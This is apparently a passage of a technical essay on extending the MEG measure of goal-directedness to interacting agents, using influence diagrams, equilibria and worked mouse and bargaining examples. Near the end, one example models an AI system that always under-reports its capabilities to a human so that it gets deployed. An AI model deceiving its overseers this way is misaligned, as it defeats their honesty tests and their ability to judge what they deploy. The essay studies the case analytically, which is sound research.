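Under outcome independence, U_a is the same whatever b does. The probabilities in π_b then add up to 1 and drop out of the formula, so the observer doesn't need to know that b exists. If we assume only policy independence, b's moves stay in the formula, but π_b is a fixed table of probabilities, like the one for the position of the cheese. If we assume neither, π_b changes with a's policy, and the value of a single move by a depends on a's whole policy.

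MEG's definition requires only policy independence. MacDermott and colleagues define an influence diagram as having a fixed probability table for every variable that isn't a decision. To find which expected utilities agent a can attain, and the most random policy that attains each one, the observer varies a's policy and keeps all the other tables fixed. The last step, averaging the log score over a's actual behaviour, doesn't need the assumption because both a and b follow their actual policies.

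The definition allows b's move to be one of the chance variables. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended influence diagrams by giving each agent its own decisions and utilities. They point out that once we specify how an agent decides, its decision becomes an ordinary chance variable. Doing this for every agent but one leaves a single-agent diagram in which the others still affect the outcome. The observer therefore chooses whether to assume outcome independence, and can drop the assumption by adding a variable for b's move.

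The methods of Orseau et al. and Everitt et al. also rely on policy independence, while the procedure of Kenton et al. tests whether one agent's policy responds to another's.

The two assumptions can also fail separately. The earlier rival that runs left every morning out of habit violates only outcome independence. The other assumption fails alone if only mouse a can smell the cheese and mouse b sees which way a goes before moving. Mouse b is much bigger and eats everything if it turns up at the right place, so what it gets from any given move depends only on where the cheese is. But once b regularly follows a, a has a reason to lead it the wrong way. Koller and Milch describe a card game with the same structure, in which one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player can't tell what a bet reveals about the card without knowing the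 first player's rule for betting. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that seeing another agent's move isn't always enough.

### Case A: a mouse that avoids company

Sometimes it is enough. Suppose there are two equal piles of cheese, and b goes to each of them half the time. Mouse a sees where b goes and takes the other pile with probability 0.95. A shared pile is worth nothing to a, because b eats it all. (The numbers in this case and in cases B and C are calculated here and don't come from an experiment.)

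An observer who leaves b out records only which pile a takes, and a takes each pile half the time. a therefore does exactly as well as a mouse choosing at random, whatever utilities the observer assigns to the two piles. Its MEG is 0, although anyone who watched both mice could predict a's move 95% of the time.

Now suppose the utility also depends on b's move, and is 1 if a has a pile to itself and 0 if they share one. The best forecast has β = ln 19 = 2.94 and gives the better pile a probability of 0.95. Its average log score is −0.20, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so a's MEG is 0.49 nats.

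MacDermott and colleagues explicitly allow this. Here, b's move plays the same role as the instruction given to an instruction-following agent, and leaving it out of the target hid a's goal.

Leaving b out can also make mouse a appear to have a goal it doesn't have. If b always went left, a would take the right-hand pile 95% of the time, and "a wants the right-hand pile" would score 0.49. If b then started going right, a would switch to the left, and the same forecast would have an average log score of −2.85, far worse than a coin flip. The hypothesis that a wants a pile to itself would predict a's moves as well as before, because a sees b's move before choosing and its best reply to each move is the same however often b makes it. In this case the observer has to give up outcome independence but doesn't need to worry about policy independence.

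### Keeping track of what the other agent remembers

Treating b as a chance variable is easy when there is one decision. Over many steps, b's next move may depend on what it remembers, such as where it last found cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm is for Markov decision processes, so the state has to include b's memory, which in the worst case is b's entire history. If b has two possible observations and two possible moves at each step, it has over a million possible histories after ten steps.

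*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) considers how one agent can find its best reply to others whose policies are fixed. The obvious model contains the state of the whole world and the internal states of all the other agents, but it is computationally intractable to solve. The paper proposes modeling only the parts of the world that concern the one agent, with a description of how everything else influences them. For mouse a, that description might be the probability that b reaches each pile at each step, without the rest of what b knows or does.

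According to *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020), solving this smaller model is equivalent to finding a best response in the full one, provided the other agents' policies are fixed first. So even methods designed to represent other agents' influence can drop the assumption of outcome independence but still assume policy independence.

### Cycles between moves and cycles between policies

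Rajcic and Søgaard draw their two mice as a causal network with a cycle. They infer that the joint probability distribution no longer splits into a product of tables, and that this makes the problem intractable.

The cycle comes from a contradiction in the example. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows, so if each mouse sees the other's decision, there is an arrow from a's decision to b's and another one back. But if the mice move at the same moment, neither can know the other's move in time to use it. Without those two arrows the cycle disappears, and the distribution is

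P(s) × π_a(d_a | s) × π_b(d_b | s) × P(u_a, u_b | s, d_a, d_b).

If b sees a's move before choosing, then a moved first, and only the arrow from a's move to b's belongs in the graph. If the mice keep reacting to each other, each moment gets its own variables, and every arrow points forwards in time.

Koller and Milch's diagrams have no cycles by definition, and two of their five small examples have simultaneous moves. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) keeps this requirement in its causal games, which extend the diagrams to cover interventions. A separate graph, the relevance graph, shows whose policy matters to whose, and it can have cycles. When both mice want to get to the cheese first, each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, so arrows run both ways between their policies. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly say that the relevance graph of the competitive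 game is cyclic, but this doesn't make the causal graph of the mice's moves cyclic. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* makes the same separation, with an acyclic graph for events and a possibly cyclic one for the mechanisms behind them.

A cycle between policies makes some questions harder. As Hammond and colleagues note, many combinations of policies may be consistent with the cycle, or none, so knowing what the mice want may not tell us what they will do. Measuring MEG is easier because the mice's policies are already fixed. With those policies filled in, the distribution is the ordinary product above.

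### Why cooperation doesn't remove the dependence

The claim about the cooperative version is also mistaken. If agent a benefits when agent b finds the cheese, then b's decision affects a's utility. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) models agents with a common goal this way, with an expected reward that depends on the actions of all the agents.

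Mouse a's best move can depend on b's policy too. Suppose one piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, neither mouse can smell it, and both eat if either finds it. If b goes left 90% of the time, they find the cheese 95% of the time when a goes right, but only 55% of the time when a goes left. If b switches to going right 90% of the time, a should go left.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's own version, the mice can smell the cheese, and the dependence is less of a problem because going towards the cheese is best for mouse a whatever mouse b does. If b finds the cheese 70% of the time, the pair always succeed when a goes the right way and succeed 70% of the time when it doesn't. This is a smaller difference than if a were alone, but MEG ignores scale, so a mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time still scores 0.19. But if b always finds the cheese, a's choice has no effect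 on whether the pair succeed, and a's MEG is 0 even though it behaves just as before.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) describes when a cooperative task separates into single-agent tasks. The state of the world must divide into parts, one for each agent. Each agent's actions and observations must concern only its own part, and the observations together must reveal the whole state. The team's reward must also be a sum of separate rewards, one for each agent. The paper's main example fails only this last condition. Two robots on a grid are trying to meet as soon as possible, and each can observe and control only its own position. The time until they meet isn't a sum of separate results for each robot, and neither robot can choose a sensible direction without some idea of where the other is heading.

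Planning can be much harder for several agents that share a goal than for one agent alone. Finding the best policy for one agent with partial information is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Bernstein and colleagues prove that with two or more such agents and a shared reward, the problem is NEXP-complete. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

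Their proof uses a task in which two agents each see the position of one square in a large grid and choose a tile for it. Neither knows which square the other has been given, and the team loses a point if the two tiles clash. An agent can't tell whether a tile is a good choice without knowing what the other agent would put on each square.

These results are about finding the best pair of policies. They don't apply to an observer who already knows b's policy and wants to score a, since a then faces a single-agent problem.

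### When the other agent responds

Policy independence is harder to give up, because there is no single variable to add. A standard assumption in causal modelling is that each mechanism in a system is independent of the others, so changing one leaves the rest unchanged. Hammond and colleagues point out that games break this assumption, because agents choose their policies in light of each other's.

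A job market illustrates the difference. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university, which costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. A firm sees only whether the worker went, and decides whether to offer a job worth 5 to the worker. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the firm hires only graduates.

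Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of type. If the firm still hires only graduates, a worker's expected utility is 1.75. But if the firm learns about the lottery before it sets its hiring rule, it will hire everyone, because non-graduates are now as likely to be hard-working as graduates. The worker's expected utility is then 4.25. Hammond and colleagues call the lottery a post-policy intervention in the first case, because the agents have already chosen their policies, and a pre-policy intervention in the second.

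An observer computing MEG always answers the first kind of question. To score the worker, the observer works out how well other policies would do against the firm's present hiring rule. By that calculation, a worker who skips university earns nothing, although workers would earn 5 if they all skipped it and the firm adjusted.

### Case B: two mice and two unequal piles

The worker gets a sensible score because going to university is the best response to the firm's rule. But in other games, a perfectly rational agent can appear to have no goal.

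Suppose two mice choose at the same time between a pile of 4 pieces of cheese and a pile of 3. If they choose the same pile, they split it equally. If b takes the larger pile with probability q, a can expect

- 4 − 2q from the larger pile, and
- 1.5 + 1.5q from the smaller one.

These are equal when q = 5/7. If both mice take the larger pile with probability 5/7, neither can do better by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. (There are two others, in which one mouse always takes the larger pile and the other always takes the smaller one.)

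The table shows what an observer would conclude about a after watching the mice play this equilibrium for a long time:

| What the observer assumes | Best β | MEG with sign (nats) | Prediction for a if b leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| a values piles by size, and b is left out | 0.92 | 0.09 | Larger pile 71% of the time |
| a values what it eats, and b takes the larger pile 5/7 of the time | Any value | 0 | None |
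| The same, but b takes the larger pile 70% of the time | 18.3 | 0.09 | Larger pile almost always |
| The same, but b takes the larger pile 73% of the time | −16.7 | −0.09 | Smaller pile almost always |

In the first row, the observer ignores b and supposes that a simply prefers bigger piles. The forecast matches a's behaviour exactly, and no forecast could do better while b is around. A model that leaves out the other agent can therefore predict well, as long as that agent keeps behaving in the same way. When b leaves, the forecast fails because the observer has mistaken the effect of competition for clumsiness. It still gives a 71% chance that a takes the larger pile, but a rational mouse with no rival would take it every time.

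In the second row, the observer includes b as a chance variable and models everything correctly. Agent a's expected payoff is now 2.57 pieces from either pile. Every policy has the same expected utility, so the only maximum entropy policy is the uniform one and a's MEG is exactly 0. MEG is also 0 whenever a rational agent mixes between all its options in equilibrium, because the agent would drop any option that was worse than the rest. If the grid also had an empty corner that a never visited, a's MEG would be 0.41, all of it from avoiding the corner and none from how a chose between the piles.

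The last two rows show how easily that 0 changes when an observer estimates b's policy from a record, since the estimate will usually be slightly off 5/7. If the estimate is 70%, the larger pile seems to be worth 2.60 and the smaller one 2.55, and a large β turns this difference into a preference for the larger pile. If the estimate is 73%, the smaller pile seems better and a appears to be avoiding food. MEG's scale invariance is usually an advantage, but here it gives a difference of 0.05 the same weight as a difference of 1.

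The problem comes from holding b's policy fixed. Mouse b leaves mouse a indifferent only because b is responding to a. If a always took the larger pile and b adapted, b would switch to the smaller one, and a would get 4 pieces instead of 2.57.

The observer can't simply build b's response into the environment. If a takes the larger pile with probability p and b always makes its best reply, a's expected utility is 3 − p when p is below 5/7, and 1.5 + 2.5p when p is above it. The expected utility jumps at 5/7, and each pile no longer has a fixed value for β to multiply, so the formula for the maximum entropy policies doesn't apply. This model would also make a seem to pass up the 4 pieces it could get by always taking the larger pile, because it treats a as choosing first and waiting for b to adjust, when a mouse in equilibrium is replying to b. A model of this game has to explain both policies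 together, as equilibrium methods do.

The problem also affects MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm, which runs forecast policies in the environment to adjust β. It might start with a forecast that flips a coin. Against b's old policy, a coin-flipping mouse gets 2.57 pieces, the same as a, so the difference is 0 and the search stops. But if b learns quickly enough to adapt during the test, it will always take the larger pile and the coin-flipping mouse will get 2.5. The algorithm would then find a difference of 0.07, even though a's behaviour hasn't changed.

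### Case C: an offer that nobody makes

In the third case, one agent shapes another's behaviour by what it would do in a situation that never arises. A proposer divides 10 coins and can offer the responder either 5 or 2. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The responder always accepts 5 but would reject 2 with probability 0.9.

An offer of 5 leaves the proposer with 5 coins, while an offer of 2 would leave it with 8 coins one time in ten, or 0.8 on average. Always offering 5 is therefore the only optimal policy for a proposer that wants money and knows the responder's policy, so its MEG for money is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

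An observer who has only a record of the game sees a long series of offers of 5, all accepted. The record contains no offers of 2, so the observer has to assume how the responder would react to one. The simplest assumption is that the responder accepts every offer. In the fitted model, an offer of 2 would then leave the proposer with 8 coins instead of 5, so the proposer seems to choose the worse option every time. Its MEG for money is still 0.69, or −0.69 with the sign correction, as if it were trying to lose money. If the observer searches for a better utility function, a preference for equal splits also scores 0.69.

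So the behaviour gets the highest possible score under three explanations: the proposer wants money and expects the responder to reject low offers, it likes equal splits, or it dislikes money. If a machine that accepts every offer replaced the responder, a proposer that wanted money would switch to offering 2, while the other two kinds would keep offering 5. We can't tell from the high score which kind we are watching, or whether the fitted model describes the responder correctly. Anyone who relied on that model and offered 2 would expect 8 coins but get 0.8 on average.

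This is the same kind of gap as in Bellot and colleagues' medical example, where nobody had seen how some patients respond when their blood pressure is high. But here the missing entry is another agent's policy, which that agent may have chosen for its effect on the proposer.

MacDermott and colleagues guard against part of this problem by requiring the observer to run policies in the environment. If the observer makes some offers of 2, the responder will reject most of them, and the proposer's score for money becomes positive again. To distinguish a desire for money from a preference for equal splits, the observer would also have to change the responder, for example by using the machine.

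Even the test offers rely on policy independence. The responder gives up 2 coins each time it rejects a low offer, and may do so only to keep future offers at 5. If low offers keep coming anyway, it might start accepting them. An observer who tested for too long would then find that an offer of 2 earns 8 coins, and would wrongly conclude that the proposer had been offering more than it needed to.

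A short test is enough here. Offering 2 would be the better choice only if the responder accepted it more than 62.5% of the time. When the true rate is 10%, 20 test offers estimate it with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the estimate is very unlikely to land above 62.5%. No practical number of tests would be enough for the two mice, because the sign of a's score depends on whether b takes the larger pile slightly more or slightly less than 5/7 of the time.

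## Models in which agents respond to each other

The game with piles of 4 and 3 pieces needs a model that explains both mice's policies together. Game theorists solve for the two policies at once, and several kinds of model extend this approach to agents with many decisions, partial information or mistaken beliefs about each other.

### Influence diagrams with several agents

Koller and Milch assign every decision and every utility in an influence diagram to an agent and solve the diagram by finding a Nash equilibrium.

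In one example, Alice wants to build a patio with a view of the ocean, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard is in the way. She can poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree looks sick, and he can pay a tree doctor to visit, which makes the tree less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether a doctor came but not how the tree is doing.

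Before deciding whether to poison the tree, Alice would want to know how readily Bob calls the doctor. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's policy, because he can see the tree's condition, and its chances of survival depend on that condition and whether he calls the doctor, regardless of why it fell ill. Bob's policy can therefore change which policy is best for Alice, which makes his decision strategically relevant to her decision about the poison, but her decision isn't relevant to his.

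Koller and Milch find such dependencies from the arrows alone. To test whether b's decision is relevant to a's, we add a variable that stands for b's policy and points into b's decision. Then we suppose we know everything a knows when it chooses, and which action it takes. If learning b's policy could still change our predictions about the utilities that a's decision affects, b's decision is relevant.

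Two rules determine whether learning one variable could give us information about another. Information passes along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless we already know the variable in the middle. It passes between two causes of a common effect only if we know the effect or something the effect influences, directly or indirectly.

For the mouse that sees where its rival goes and then picks the other pile, the rival's policy isn't relevant, because it affects the mouse only through a move the mouse has already seen. For the rival that can't smell the cheese but sees which way the first mouse goes, the first mouse's policy is relevant even though the rival sees the move. The move depends on both the policy and the position of the cheese, so once the rival has seen the move, it can learn something about the cheese from the policy. For example, if the first mouse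 always runs the wrong way, a move to the left means that the cheese is on the right.

The test finds every dependency, but it can also indicate one that doesn't exist under the model's actual probabilities and utilities. Any dependency it indicates would be real under some choice of probabilities and utilities for the same graph. For example, when two cooperating mice can both smell the cheese, the test connects their decisions, even though going towards the cheese is best for each mouse whatever the other does.

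### Solving one decision at a time

The relevance graph has an arrow from each decision to every decision it relies on. If these arrows form no cycles, at least one decision relies on no others. We can find the best policy for that decision, treat it as a chance variable, and repeat the process on the smaller problem that remains. In the tree example, we solve Bob's decision first. Alice's decision about the patio comes next, because she needs to know what a doctor's visit implies about the tree, and the decision about the poison comes last. Koller and Milch prove that this procedure gives a Nash equilibrium, provided that agents never forget what they have seen and done.

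When two mice choose between the piles at the same moment, each decision depends on the other, so neither can be solved first. Koller and Milch group such decisions together and solve the groups in order, treating each as a small game.

Koller and Milch tested the method on landowners along a road that is being built from north to south. When the road reaches a plot, its owner decides what to build, knowing what stands immediately to the north but not what will stand to the south or across the road. All three neighbours affect the plot's value. Each decision relies on those for the plots opposite and to the south, but not on those for the plots to the north, whose buildings the owner can already see, so the groups are pairs of plots that face each other. With four plots and three types of building, a table of every combination of deterministic policies would have more than 10<sup>27</sup>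 entries. Koller and Milch solved the game for 34 plots in an hour and 21 minutes on 2001 hardware.

The groups here stay small however long the road is. Within each group, Koller and Milch used ordinary game trees, which grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, used the structure inside groups as well as between them, and solved much larger games than earlier methods could.

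Even a game without cycles can have several equilibria. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) describe two driverless taxis that choose, one after the other, whether to wait outside an expensive hotel or the cheap one next door. In one equilibrium, the second taxi's policy is to wait at the expensive hotel whatever happens, so the first taxi goes to the cheap one. But if the first taxi did choose the expensive hotel, the second would get a payoff of 2 by joining it and 3 by going next door, so its threat to join isn't credible. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring every policy to be best in each part of the game that can be solved separately, including parts that are never reached. Only one of the game's three deterministic equilibria is subgame perfect.

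This requirement can fill gaps in an observer's record, though not always correctly. The proposer in the earlier example always offered 5 of 10 coins because the responder would have rejected an offer of 2. An observer who assumed that the responder wanted only money would use subgame perfection to predict that the responder would accept 2 coins, and would again conclude that the proposer was giving money away.

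### Causal games

The arrows in Koller and Milch's diagrams need only represent probabilities and information. In the causal games that Hammond and colleagues published in 2023, arrows also represent causes, so the games can model interventions such as the lottery for university places described earlier. Each variable also has a mechanism variable, as in the work of Kenton and colleagues.

Hammond and colleagues then add a rule for how each agent chooses its policy, given the others' policies and the probabilities in the game. If every agent picks a best response, the result is a Nash equilibrium. The rule can also describe limited rationality, such as choosing any policy within some margin of the best. This makes the framework useful for measuring goal-directedness, because such a measure has to allow for mistakes.

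The rule may permit several sets of policies, so a question can have several answers. In the job market described earlier, the worker's expected utility is 5 in equilibria where nobody goes to university, 4 in one where half of the hard workers go, and 3.5 where everyone does. A worker who went to university can therefore expect 4 or 3.5, because nobody goes in the other equilibria. If we force a worker to go without telling the firm, the expected utility could be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5. A causal game gives all these answers, and the observer needs further evidence to narrow them down.

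Answering questions about what would have happened otherwise requires another assumption. If an agent randomises, its policy gives the probability of each action but doesn't determine what the agent would have done in a different situation on the same occasion. Hammond and colleagues assume that the agent would have made a new random choice.

### The rationality parameter for several agents

MEG's forecasts allow for mistakes through the rationality parameter β. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, apply the same idea to every player at once. Each player favours better actions noisily and assumes that the others do too. In the most common version, two players a and b satisfy

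P_a(d) ∝ exp(β × E[U_a | d, P_b]) and P_b(d) ∝ exp(β × E[U_b | d, P_a]).

A quantal response equilibrium is a pair of policies, each of which is the maximum entropy policy against the other. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that one always exists.

Suppose both mice have the same β and take the larger pile with the same probability q. With the payoffs worked out earlier, the larger pile is worth 2.5 − 3.5q more than the smaller one, so

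q / (1 − q) = exp(β × (2.5 − 3.5q)).

At β = 1 the solution is q = 0.60. The odds on the left are then 1.5, and the right-hand side is exp(0.4), also about 1.5. As β rises, q approaches 5/7, its value in the Nash equilibrium. The table compares this model with that of an observer who leaves out the rival and assumes that a mouse prefers larger piles.

| β in equilibrium | Each mouse takes the larger pile | β with the rival left out | Larger pile if the rival leaves: equilibrium model | Larger pile if the rival leaves: rival left out |
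|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.40 | 73% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.55 | 88% | 64% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.72 | 99% | 67% |
| Infinite | 71% | 0.92 | 100% | 71% |

A mouse that takes the larger pile 71% of the time is perfectly rational according to the equilibrium model, but seems rather careless if we ignore its rival.

An observer who measured b's policy and treated it as a chance variable would find the same β as the equilibrium model in every row but the last, where any β fits. The equilibrium model avoids this problem because it must also fit b's policy. It is also less sensitive to sampling error. After 200 observed choices, the estimate of q has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so an observer can't distinguish a β of 7 from perfect rationality. This hardly matters for prediction, since either kind of mouse would almost always take the larger pile if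 its rival left. In the single-agent model, an error of this size could reverse the sign of β.

Cooperation can also make agents look less goal-directed than they are. Suppose two mice can smell the cheese and each gets 1 if either finds it. With β = 2, a mouse on its own would go the right way 88% of the time. A mistake matters less when a partner may find the cheese anyway, so in equilibrium each mouse goes the right way only 66% of the time. An observer who overlooked the partner would estimate a β of 0.67 instead of 2.

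A game can have several quantal response equilibria, just as it can have several Nash equilibria. Above a β of about 1.2, the game with two piles has two more, in which the mice behave differently from each other. At β = 2, for example, one mouse takes the larger pile 98% of the time and the other takes it 13% of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey show that their model can be used to select one Nash equilibrium in generic games, meaning those without special coincidences in the payoffs. One finds it by starting at β = 0, where everyone chooses at random, and following the equilibrium as β rises. The game with two piles isn't generic because the mice are identical, and the path splits at about 1.2. If one mouse got slightly more from the larger pile, the path would lead to the equilibrium in which that mouse always takes the larger pile.

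Quantal response equilibrium can also explain too much. The exponential formula is only one way to describe mistakes, and Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that if the observer may choose the distribution of errors freely, some quantal response equilibrium fits any behaviour in any game of this kind. A utility function that rewards a creature for twitching exactly as it does has a similar problem. The chapter *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* explains that mild conditions on the errors limit which behaviour the model can fit. One such condition is that players choose better actions more often than worse ones. If our two mice follow the same rule, this condition alone confines q to between 1/2 and 5/7. If both took the larger pile 80% of the time, for example, the smaller pile would be worth more to each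 of them, so they would be choosing the worse action more often.

### One agent's view of the others

In an equilibrium, each agent's policy fits what the others really do. Other models describe one agent's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs may be wrong.

An interactive POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process in which the agent also has beliefs about how the other agent makes decisions. Suppose mouse a thinks b is equally likely to be a mouse that always takes the larger pile or one that flips a coin, so it expects b to take the larger pile 75% of the time. That makes the larger pile worth 2.5 pieces to a and the smaller one 2.63, so a takes the smaller one. If b takes the smaller pile too, a learns that b flips a coin. The larger pile is now worth 3 pieces and the smaller one 2.25, so a switches to the larger pile.

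The candidate models can be agents with beliefs of their own. A rational b that thinks a flips a coin would always take the larger pile, like the first model above. To represent this, a needs a model of b's model of a, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that interactive POMDPs suffer from the curse of dimensionality, because the agent has to keep track of both the world and the possible models. If there are ten possible models at each of three levels (a's model of b, the model of a inside it, and the model of b inside that), there are 1,000 combinations for every state of the world.

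Cognitive hierarchy models limit agents' reasoning about each other to a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player chooses at random, and each higher level chooses the best response to a mixture of the levels below it. In the game with two piles, a level-1 mouse takes the larger pile because it assumes its rival chooses at random. Suppose that 20% of mice are at level 0, 40% at level 1 and 40% at level 2. A level-2 mouse assumes that none of its rivals are at level 2, so it thinks a third of them are at level 0 and the rest are at level 1. It therefore expects a rival to take the larger pile 83% of the time, and takes the smaller one.

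Half of the population's choices are then for the larger pile. The pooled choices would look random to an observer, although 80% of the mice always do what they think is best. Following individual mice would show which ones choose consistently, but the level-2 mice always take the smaller pile, so the observer would still need to know their beliefs to tell that they are doing what they think is best.

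Rajcic and Søgaard cite Camerer, Ho and Chong for the claim that people don't reason beyond two or three levels of the hierarchy. They take this as a sign of how hard recursive modelling is. It also means that an observer's model of such people can stop at the same depth.

### When agents disagree about the game

Standard multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) assume that everyone knows the game, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. Each agent in its models has beliefs about which diagram is correct and about what the other agents believe, and these beliefs may be inconsistent.

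In one example, an AI system can report its capabilities as low or high before a human decides whether to deploy it. They are high with probability 0.1. The human already knows the true level and is testing for honesty, so the human's best policy is to deploy the system only if it tells the truth. But the system thinks that the human relies on its report and that the human wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. The system gets a utility of 1 if deployed and −1 if not, so it always reports low capabilities. When its capabilities are high, the human catches the lie and doesn't deploy it.

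These policies aren't a Nash equilibrium of either the real game or the game the system believes it is playing, but the system is doing its best given its beliefs. Its MEG for being deployed depends on which game the observer uses. In the real game, the system is deployed 90% of the time, as if it chose the right report nine times out of ten, and scores 0.37 nats. In the game it believes it is playing, always reporting low capabilities is the only optimal policy, so it scores the maximum of 0.69 nats. A model based on this second game also predicts that the system will start telling the truth if it learns what the human knows.

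One can define a Nash equilibrium for games with inconsistent beliefs, but Foxabbott and colleagues consider it unrealistic because it allows the system to expect the human to act at random in the game that both supposedly believe in, which a rational human would have no reason to do. They therefore propose a solution for beliefs of limited depth. At the lowest level, an agent treats everyone else's policy as a fixed part of the environment and solves a single-agent problem. The agent one level up predicts that choice and chooses its best response, and so on up to the real agents.

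The bottom level is policy independence, the assumption that MEG makes. In this framework, it is a claim about how an agent thinks, so it can be true of one agent and false of another. It is true of a level-1 mouse, which treats its rival as a coin. An observer modeling this mouse should assume policy independence, but should use the policy the mouse believes its rival has, which may differ from the rival's real policy.

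### Does mutual influence make measurement intractable?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that mutual influence is intractable to model. They say that Koller and Milch's method scales exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and that collapsing a cycle into a single node, as the paper on the taxis does, leaves a game tree that also grows exponentially.

This is true of large groups of decisions that all depend on each other. But in general, the amount of computation depends on the size of these groups as well as the total number of decisions, which is why the model with 34 landowners was manageable. The game with two piles is cyclic, but solving it takes only one equation.

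*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed results on computational complexity. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes finding fixed points of continuous functions. It is NP-hard even to decide whether an agent could get more than a given expected utility when every other agent's policy is fixed. This remains true when the graph is close enough to a tree that the probabilities are easy to calculate.

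But with everyone else's policy fixed, this is a single-agent problem. Fox and colleagues likewise derive the hardness of checking an equilibrium from the single-agent case. So a large influence diagram can be intractable even with only one agent, and researchers still measure goal-directedness in environments small or regular enough for the algorithms to work. The results also indicate that an equilibrium without randomisation is quick to find if no cycles connect the agents' policies, each decision depends on only a few observed variables, and best responses are quick to compute.

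Counting policies can make a problem look harder than it is. An agent that observes five yes-or-no facts before choosing between two actions has 2<sup>32</sup> deterministic policies, about 4.3 billion. But if its rivals' policies are fixed, it can choose the best action separately for each of the 32 possible observations.

An observer who already knows the agents' policies can compute MEG for one of them without finding an equilibrium. The observer needs equilibria to explain the policies together or to predict how they will change.

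A different problem is that a game may have no equilibrium when an agent has limited memory. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Depending on his role, Bob wins either if the coins match or if they differ. He must register his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he registered, and he forfeits if the two choices disagree. If he always makes the same choice, Alice can exploit it, and if he randomises separately at each step, he sometimes forfeits. An equilibrium exists only if he can randomise once at the start and follow the resulting plan, so an observer who assumed separate randomisation would not find one.

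A correlated equilibrium is a weaker kind of solution that can be easier to compute. A mediator privately recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring the advice. For the mice, the mediator could flip a coin to decide which mouse goes to which pile. Each would then get 3.5 pieces on average, compared with 2.57 in the equilibrium where both randomise. Fox and colleagues define a version in which agents receive each recommendation only when they need it, and show that it can be found in polynomial time when the graph is close enough to a tree and each agent remembers enough. However, someone who watched only one of the mice would see it choose a pile seemingly at random, and would have to know about the mediator to see that the mouse was perfectly rational.

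Each model therefore has its own cost:

| Model | What the observer must supply | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent influence diagram | Every agent's utilities and observations | Large groups of interdependent decisions; several equilibria |
| Quantal response equilibrium | The same, with a β for each agent | A new equilibrium for every β tried; several equilibria at high β |
| Interactive POMDP | One agent's beliefs about the world and the others | Candidate models that multiply at each level |
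| Cognitive hierarchy | The share of agents at each level | One best response per level, so usually cheap |
| Influence diagram with beliefs of limited depth | What each agent believes about the game and about others' beliefs | Branching beliefs, which are hard to observe |

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that game theory restricts the possible intentions, because the observer must assume cooperation or competition, along with perfect information and common knowledge. Multi-agent influence diagrams don't require perfect information, and the agents' utilities can combine shared and conflicting interests. The objection is stronger for common knowledge, which the standard diagrams assume. Foxabbott and colleagues show how to drop this assumption, but the observer then has to find out what the agents believe. For small games this is a bigger obstacle than computing time, since two mice with different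 beliefs can behave identically.

### What MEG would need for several agents

MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for one agent at a time. An extension to several agents could use quantal response equilibria as its forecasts and keep the log score, but anyone defining it would have to answer several questions that don't arise for a single agent.

A measure that models agents responding to each other would need a hypothesis about every agent's utility, because an error about one agent makes the measurement of another inaccurate. If an observer of the game with two piles wrongly assumed that b flips a coin, they would infer from a's 71% that a's β is 1.22 instead of infinity. The measure would also need a separate β for each agent, because a shared β would make the result depend on the scale of each agent's utilities. MEG solves this problem for one agent.

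It would then need a rule for choosing between equilibria. Suppose a always takes the larger pile and b always takes the smaller one. A forecast based on this equilibrium gains 1.39 nats per round over uniform guessing. An observer who gave equal weight to all three Nash equilibria would gain 0.47 nats in the first round. The choice matters less with a long record, because the observer soon learns which equilibrium the mice are playing. Starting with equal weights lowers the total gain over the whole record by at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

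Games also raise the question of what the score should measure. When both mice take the larger pile with probability 5/7, the equilibrium forecast gains only 0.09 nats for each mouse, because competition makes them hard to predict. A measure in nats would therefore give them a low score, although both are perfectly rational and β would be infinite. The two measures already differ for a single agent with several equally good options, but in games they can differ even when no two outcomes are equally good.

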